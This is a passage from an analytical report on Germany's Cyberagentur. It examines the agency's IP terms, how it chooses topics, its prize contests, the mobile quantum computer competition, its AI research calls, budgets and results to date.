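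The start-up should allow for this when it sets its price. If it sees a one-in-four chance of ever receiving such an offer, and a 50 percent chance that the agency would then agree, the opportunity is worth 100,000 euros under SPRIND's terms, 50,000 with a veto and nothing with full transfer. It should therefore ask for 50,000 euros more than under SPRIND's terms if there is a veto, and 100,000 more if it has to give up all its rights. For three competing teams, full transfer would cost the agency 150,000 euros more than a veto.

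The 100,000 euros a team adds to its price for these rights is little money in a competition worth millions, which partly explains why the agency can ask for so many of them. Rights to early research are cheap because most of it never earns anything. But the one team that succeeds gives up rights worth far more than it charged, and investors care mainly about that case.

Hummert acknowledged to Science|Business that teams sometimes worry about becoming less attractive to venture capital investors. He said that for start-ups, the prospect of German state procurement contracts "is more important than ...".

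This is plausible for a product that only security authorities would buy, such as a police forensics tool, but less convincing for a method that banks and carmakers could also use. The agency also cannot promise the later order, since PCP keeps it separate and the third state aid condition rules out preferential treatment. Hummert himself estimates that it takes about five more years after a project to get something working, and a start-up has to pay its staff during that time, quite possibly with venture capital.

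Strong state claims to research results may also discourage good teams from applying. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages raise this concern about grants, since applicants can turn to other funders if the terms are too strict. Kry10 and QBayLogic did sign contracts with the Cyberagentur, but it is not known how many other teams, if any, were put off by its terms.

As a reasonable compromise, the agency could take a free right of use for all security users and limit its veto to countries or uses listed in the contract. The start-up in Dresden could then tell an investor in advance whether Canada is a possible market.

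### Publication and open source

The Cyberagentur's *Präsentation Kurzvorstellung* (2026) says that results go to the federal government, that patents secure the technology, and that teams may publish unless secrecy rules prevent it. A team that wants a patent has to file for it before submitting a paper, because in Europe an inventor who publishes first can usually no longer get one.

For universities, a ban on publishing can be worse than losing a patent. Doctoral students normally have to publish their dissertations, so a three-year ban like the one in the HAL2027 agreement could delay a degree. The economics ministry's model contract for licensed research is better because it lets the university use the results for teaching and research, subject to the agreed confidentiality. A university bidding for a Cyberagentur contract should ask for a similar right and a deadline by which the agency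 must clear or block a manuscript.

The Cyberagentur is also open to releasing results as open source. In the InSuReCS questionnaire, it asks companies whether they would be willing to release theirs this way to strengthen the research community and Germany as a research location. It already pays for open-source work in its programme on provably secure IT. According to the Cyberagentur, Kry10 and the Munich company PlanV are using part of their funding to develop seL4, a freely available operating system kernel with mathematically verified security.

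Software cannot be both open source and subject to a veto on use abroad, because anyone in the world may use the code once it is public. Publishing the code makes sense for a kernel, since more users means more people checking and improving it, but not for a tool that exploits weaknesses in other people's systems. The agency therefore has to decide which approach to take for each result, preferably before signing the contract, because a start-up that plans to sell licences needs to know whether its product will later be free.

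## Which high-risk projects does this method favour?

The Cyberagentur has a long process for choosing the research question before teams compete. It usually starts with the security users, and it probably shapes the research as much as the jury does later.

### How a need becomes a call

According to Science|Business, the Cyberagentur has "connectors" in the armed forces, police and intelligence services who pass on ideas for projects. Workshops and discussions in a scientific council then narrow the ideas down. The agency gives priority to the needs of these bodies, but topics can also come from its own analysis of technology trends.

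The federal government, which owns the Cyberagentur, approved a strategy in 2023 that limits the agency to 15 subject areas. Within these, the agency chooses its own programmes. Staff can ask its ethics commission for an opinion on a topic they consider highly problematic.

Users rarely supply a finished research question. Hummert told Science|Business that ideas from the armed forces are often not feasible, and that the agency tries to anticipate needs 10 to 15 years ahead instead of solving current problems. For example, a unit whose drones lose their GPS signal today needs better equipment soon, but the Cyberagentur would be more likely to ask how a swarm of robots could navigate without any satellite signal in around 2040.

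The limits on technology readiness favour the same kind of project. The agency's traditional ceiling was level 4, at which a technology works in the laboratory. In individual cases it may now go up to level 6, at which developers have demonstrated the technology in a realistic environment. The agency can therefore take a promising prototype out of the laboratory itself, whereas before it needed another authority to pay for that step.

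### A committee instead of a programme manager

*Neue Cyberagentur* (2019), a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes the Cyberagentur as planned along the lines of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. DARPA is far larger. Members of parliament who questioned the federal government about the new agency put DARPA's annual budget at 3.56 billion dollars.

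Hummert says DARPA and the Cyberagentur choose topics very differently. DARPA gives "brilliant" programme managers money and the freedom to pursue their own technological visions. This can be very successful with the right manager, but Hummert thinks a programme with the wrong one has failed before it starts. The Cyberagentur's process is slower and costs more, but he hopes it leads to more successful projects.

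A committee avoids some bad topics but also tends to reject divisive ones. Suppose 30 percent of experts would back an unusual idea. A single programme manager, picked at random from those experts, would have a 30 percent chance of funding it. If five experts vote independently and the majority decides, the chance falls to 16 percent. For an idea that 80 percent of experts like, the same vote raises the chance from 80 to 94 percent. The Cyberagentur's council may not vote, but any process that aims for agreement has a similar effect.

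The process favours projects that might fail for technical reasons over projects that most experts think are a bad idea. This is a drawback for an agency with a mandate to take high risks, because some of the most disruptive research has started in the second group.

### Prize contests as a second way in

The agency's prize contests partly make up for this, because anyone can propose an idea without knowing somebody in a ministry. The first, HAL2025, was for ideas on swarms of autonomous systems and attracted 66 entries. The Cyberagentur's *Drei Finalisten starten in nächste Phase für HAL2025* (2025) lists the three finalists as a Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, the Konstanz professor Heiko Hamann, and Martin Matt, an electrical engineer. Hamann and Matt entered as individuals, and neither would have easily passed the financial test for a large research contract alone.

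Each finalist received 40,000 euros to write a detailed concept. The winner got another 100,000 and the other two shared 50,000, so the agency paid 270,000 euros in total. That is less than it paid for three of the six detailed concepts in HSK, its competition on critical infrastructure.

The contest also led to a research programme on robot swarms in crises and disasters. The Cyberagentur invited researchers to a partnering event for the programme on 28 May 2026, nine months after the award ceremony (*HAL2025 becomes IRiS*, 2026). The prize does not include a research contract, so another team may carry out a winner's idea.

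HAL2027, which opened in May 2026, concerns the secure government workplace of the future. Entrants had to assume that public administration was already fully digital. The payments are the same as before, except that second place earns 30,000 euros and third place 20,000. Any research project that follows may cost up to ten million euros and last up to five years. The agency has to name the finalists by 5 January 2027.

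The entry requirements are higher than Hummert's description of the contests suggests. He told Science|Business that anyone can send in a two-page solution, and that the swarm contest had attracted a 16-year-old hacker. For HAL2027, the Cyberagentur's *Leistungsbeschreibung* (2026) requires 12,600 to 16,200 characters (seven to nine standard German manuscript pages), with at least five references, a schedule and a budget. Individual entrants must be adults, so a 16-year-old could not enter alone.

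The agency is more open than usual about its scoring here. Under the Cyberagentur's *Teilnahmebedingungen und Hinweise zum Ideenwettbewerb* (2026), each judge ranks the three final concepts from 1 to 3 on innovation (45 percent of the score), benefit to security (30 percent) and feasibility (25 percent). The concept with the lowest average wins if it leads by at least 0.3. Otherwise the judges discuss the result.

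Suppose every judge ranks the concepts like this:

| | Innovation (0.45) | Benefit (0.30) | Feasibility (0.25) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.10 |
| Concept B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Concept C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.45 |

Concept B wins clearly, although A is the most innovative. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. If A is a breakthrough and B a modest improvement, A still gains only one place on innovation, which makes this a fairly cautious way to judge a contest for disruptive ideas.

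Most of the judges also come from the state. The six for HAL2027 are from the interior ministry, the BSI, the armed forces, the city of Cologne, a federal university for public administration and the Cyberagentur. Authorities therefore still have most of the say in which idea wins, even though the contest lets more people propose one.

The SPECTRA challenge of 2025 was faster and more practical. The Cyberagentur ran it with two innovation units of the armed forces to protect drones and other unmanned systems from jamming, false signals and takeover. idw's *First phase of the SPECTRA Challenge successfully completed* reports 46 qualified entries, 30 in a practical track and 16 in a "moonshot" track for longer-term ideas. In October, 44 teams each gave a five-minute pitch and 20 passed, according to the Cyber Innovation Hub der Bundeswehr's *Ideen für den Schutz unbemannter Systeme im Stresstest*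 (2025). The organisers honoured the winners on 4 December after tests at an airfield. Two months from pitch to prize is very quick for the agency, but the practical track was for prototypes that the armed forces could use soon, which are not the agency's usual work.

### The mobile quantum computer

The method probably suits the mobile quantum computer project better than any of the agency's other projects. Most quantum computers today need specialised laboratories. The armed forces might want one that works in the field, where there may be no data connection to a computing centre.

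In September 2024, the agency signed contracts with three teams for a four-phase competition worth over 35 million euros, according to the Cyberagentur's *Contracts with technology companies for the development of mobile quantum computers* (2024). The start-up neQxt, which works alone, and the team of Oxford Ionics and Infineon use trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The third team, Quantum Brilliance and ParityQC, uses tiny defects in synthetic diamond, which need no elaborate cooling.

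Paying for both types of hardware is sensible because nobody knows which will shrink better. If ion traps prove too fragile for a vehicle, two teams will fail but the diamond team can continue. A third type of hardware would have spread the risk further, but having two ion-trap teams lets the agency tell whether a failure is due to the technology or the team.

The Cyberagentur's competitions typically end with one team, but all three teams were still working in August 2026, after two years. The agency's *Quantum computing is becoming mobile and field-ready* (2026) reports that neQxt demonstrated a first working version, including basic computing operations and the movement of ions within the trap. neQxt says that it met the requirements of a milestone due on 31 July and exceeded some of them. The agency has not yet compared the three approaches, so it is too early to call neQxt the favourite.

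The agency now puts the funding at more than 44 million euros, but does not explain the increase from 37 million. The difference might be VAT, since 37 million plus 19 percent is about 44 million.

The agency gives all three teams the same requirements for the whole system, including size, weight, power consumption and robustness, because the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be a poor way to choose between such different machines. A jury can use these requirements to compare an ion-trap computer with a diamond-based one. Comparison is harder in the competition on secure machine learning, where the three teams are building quite different tools.

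### Which AI questions does the agency ask?

The agency's AI calls mostly concern problems that an authority would face as a user of AI. HEGEMON is about evaluating foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. An authority that buys such a model needs to know whether the model is reliable. The call on AI forensics is about examining a system's behaviour, which matters to investigators when something has gone wrong. The competition on secure machine learning covers attacks on AI systems.

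AI-as-OS, the October 2026 call on operating systems controlled by AI, is more speculative. The Cyberagentur asks whether AI could become a computer's central controller, allocating memory and managing programs, and what would keep such a machine secure and stable. The agency says it is an open question whether this is feasible or better than existing designs.

A needs-led buyer can commission research on control of AI as well as on protection from hackers, as it did with AI-as-OS. But that project concerns a particular machine that an authority might use. A general theory of how AI systems acquire goals would be harder to get through the same process, because no police force or military command is responsible for that problem.

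Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for quantum hardware. Research began about 15 months after the call in HSK and about 20 months after the start of the competition on secure machine learning. At that pace, research on AI-as-OS would begin between January and June 2028. Technology companies are already building AI deep into their operating systems, so parts of the research question may have changed by then. The agency could reduce this risk by letting teams revise their research questions when the contracts start.

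### How big are the competitions?

Hummert told Science|Business that the agency's competitions normally have budgets of 20 to 50 million euros and last perhaps five years. The known sums support this for the older programmes but not for several recent ones:

| Programme | Budget (million euros) | Within Hummert's range? |
|---|---|---|
| HSK, critical infrastructure | 30 | yes |
| Robust and secure machine learning | 25 | yes |
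| Mobile quantum computer | over 35, later over 44 | yes |
| Provably secure IT | about 42 | yes |
| Audio forensics | 3 | no |
| Disinformation in virtual reality | 6.6 | no |
| AI-as-OS | 6.5 | no |

Hummert says that competitive projects take up 80 percent of the budget, which would be about 87 million of the 109 million euros for 2026. The agency had 14 programmes running early in the year, so the average would be roughly 6.2 million euros per programme per year, or 31 million over five years. This is within Hummert's range, but the individual call is a better guide for applicants, because a team in AI-as-OS can expect only a fraction of what the quantum teams receive.

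### What the method favours

The method most clearly favours problems with a state user who can explain why the answer matters. Stifterverband's *Sicherheits- und Verteidigungsforschung neu denken* (2026), a study of German security research, supports this priority. It criticises the lack of systematic links between the country's research strengths and its security and defence needs. The Cyberagentur's connectors address that gap directly.

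The method also favours projects that can show results at regular intervals, because the agency talks to its teams online every month and meets them in person every quarter. A hardware team can show a smaller device or a lower error rate, but a mathematician may have nothing to show for two years before proving a theorem. The agency does fund theoretical work, such as research on computing with encrypted data, but this work probably does best when a team can turn it into a demonstration.

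The method also suits small teams. Hummert, who once coordinated an EU project with 18 partners in 11 countries, thinks such projects spend too much on management. Two or three partners can change direction quickly after a bad quarter. Research that needs data from twenty hospitals or power companies would be harder to organise this way.

The method works less well for questions that no authority has thought to ask. Trend analysis and the prize contests offer another way to raise such questions, and the call on disinformation in virtual reality shows that the agency takes up wider social problems. But someone still has to connect an idea to internal or external security before the agency will fund it. The agency's ownership terms will also tend to deter teams that want to keep full control of their results.

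Research on American defence contests gives some reason to worry about buyers who specify the problem. *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and colleagues, compared firms that narrowly won and narrowly lost awards in an Air Force programme that ran two kinds of competition at the same time. The Air Force specified what it wanted in conventional competitions and let firms suggest their own ideas in open ones. Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but made winners more likely to keep winning awards from the same programme.

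The Cyberagentur's approach is somewhere between the two. The agency sets the problem but lets teams choose the method, which is more open than ordering a product to a specification. Its research is also at an earlier stage than most of the work that small firms do for the Air Force. The result is a good argument for spending more on open contests, although these differences mean it does not prove that the Cyberagentur's approach fails. The agency could run ten open contests at 270,000 euros each for less than half the cost of AI-as-OS.

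Vivek Bhattacharya's *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (2021) uses data on US Department of Defense research and procurement contracts to estimate the cost of research, the uncertainty of its results and the share of the benefit that firms capture. The model suggests that a better contest design would substantially increase the total benefit to society. Simple changes such as inviting more contestants could achieve up to half of that gain, but they would leave the department worse off. A buyer that considers only its own benefit will therefore tend to invite too few teams. This supports paying for three quantum teams and counts against the virtual-reality call, which keeps only two.

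### Audits and spending

In 2018, before the agency existed, a confidential report by the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, questioned the point of founding it. The news site netzpolitik.org published the report, and its topic page *Schlagwort* calls it scathing. The government went ahead, saying it wanted to advance innovative solutions in cybersecurity. The Bundestag's defence and budget committees approved the founding in November 2019.

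The Bundesrechnungshof's *Cybersicherheit* (2025) concludes that cybersecurity needs steering and structure, and heise online's *Federal Audit Office* quotes the auditors' complaint about a "jungle of institutions and responsibilities". They were criticising the federal system as a whole, not the Cyberagentur's research. But the agency is one of several innovation bodies in security and defence, and it took three of them to run the SPECTRA contest.

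The Cyberagentur took several years to start spending much on research. Its accounts show 3.5 million euros for outside services in 2023, compared with 6.1 million for staff. In 2024 it spent 30.9 million on outside services and 8.2 million on staff. These figures understate how much the agency paid out, because it books much of the money for new contracts in later years.

### Results so far

In January, the Bundesregierung (2026) said in response to questions from the Green parliamentary group that the Cyberagentur had successfully completed five projects and discontinued 26. A month later, the agency's *Small inquiry* (2026) put the number of completed projects at six.

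Most of the Cyberagentur's competitions are meant to end with fewer teams than they started with, so its 26 discontinued projects are not in themselves a sign of failure. The armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub, which works with products closer to use, completed 101 projects and dropped only nine. The contrast suggests that the Cyberagentur does cut teams, although the government does not say how many of the 26 missed a milestone and how many lost to a better rival.

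The agency has not stopped any whole programme, and it presents this as proof of good management. It could also mean that the topics are less risky than the mandate requires, or that the programmes are too young to have failed. An agency that accepts a high risk of failure should eventually find and report that an entire topic was a dead end.

The government also says that competition "seems" to improve the quality of results. This is plausible, but the government offers no comparison with similar research done without competition. The defence ministry, which sent the answer, is jointly in charge of the agency. The government could point to an external evaluation of SPRIND that ran from August 2023 to December 2024, but it mentions none of the Cyberagentur.

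When Science|Business asked Hummert for tangible results, he named Zander Labs, the start-up with the 30-million-euro contract for brain-computer interfaces. It has developed a light, easy-to-wear headband that measures brain activity, and hospitals are testing it. That is a respectable result for early-stage research, but it provides little evidence about the value of competition, because Zander Labs worked without competing teams. It also doesn't show that a police force or military unit will use the technology.

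The teams that Science|Business contacted would not describe their experience. Hummert estimates that a project takes five years and that its results need another five. If that is right, the agency's competitions cannot be fairly judged until around the end of 2032, ten years after the first HSK contracts.
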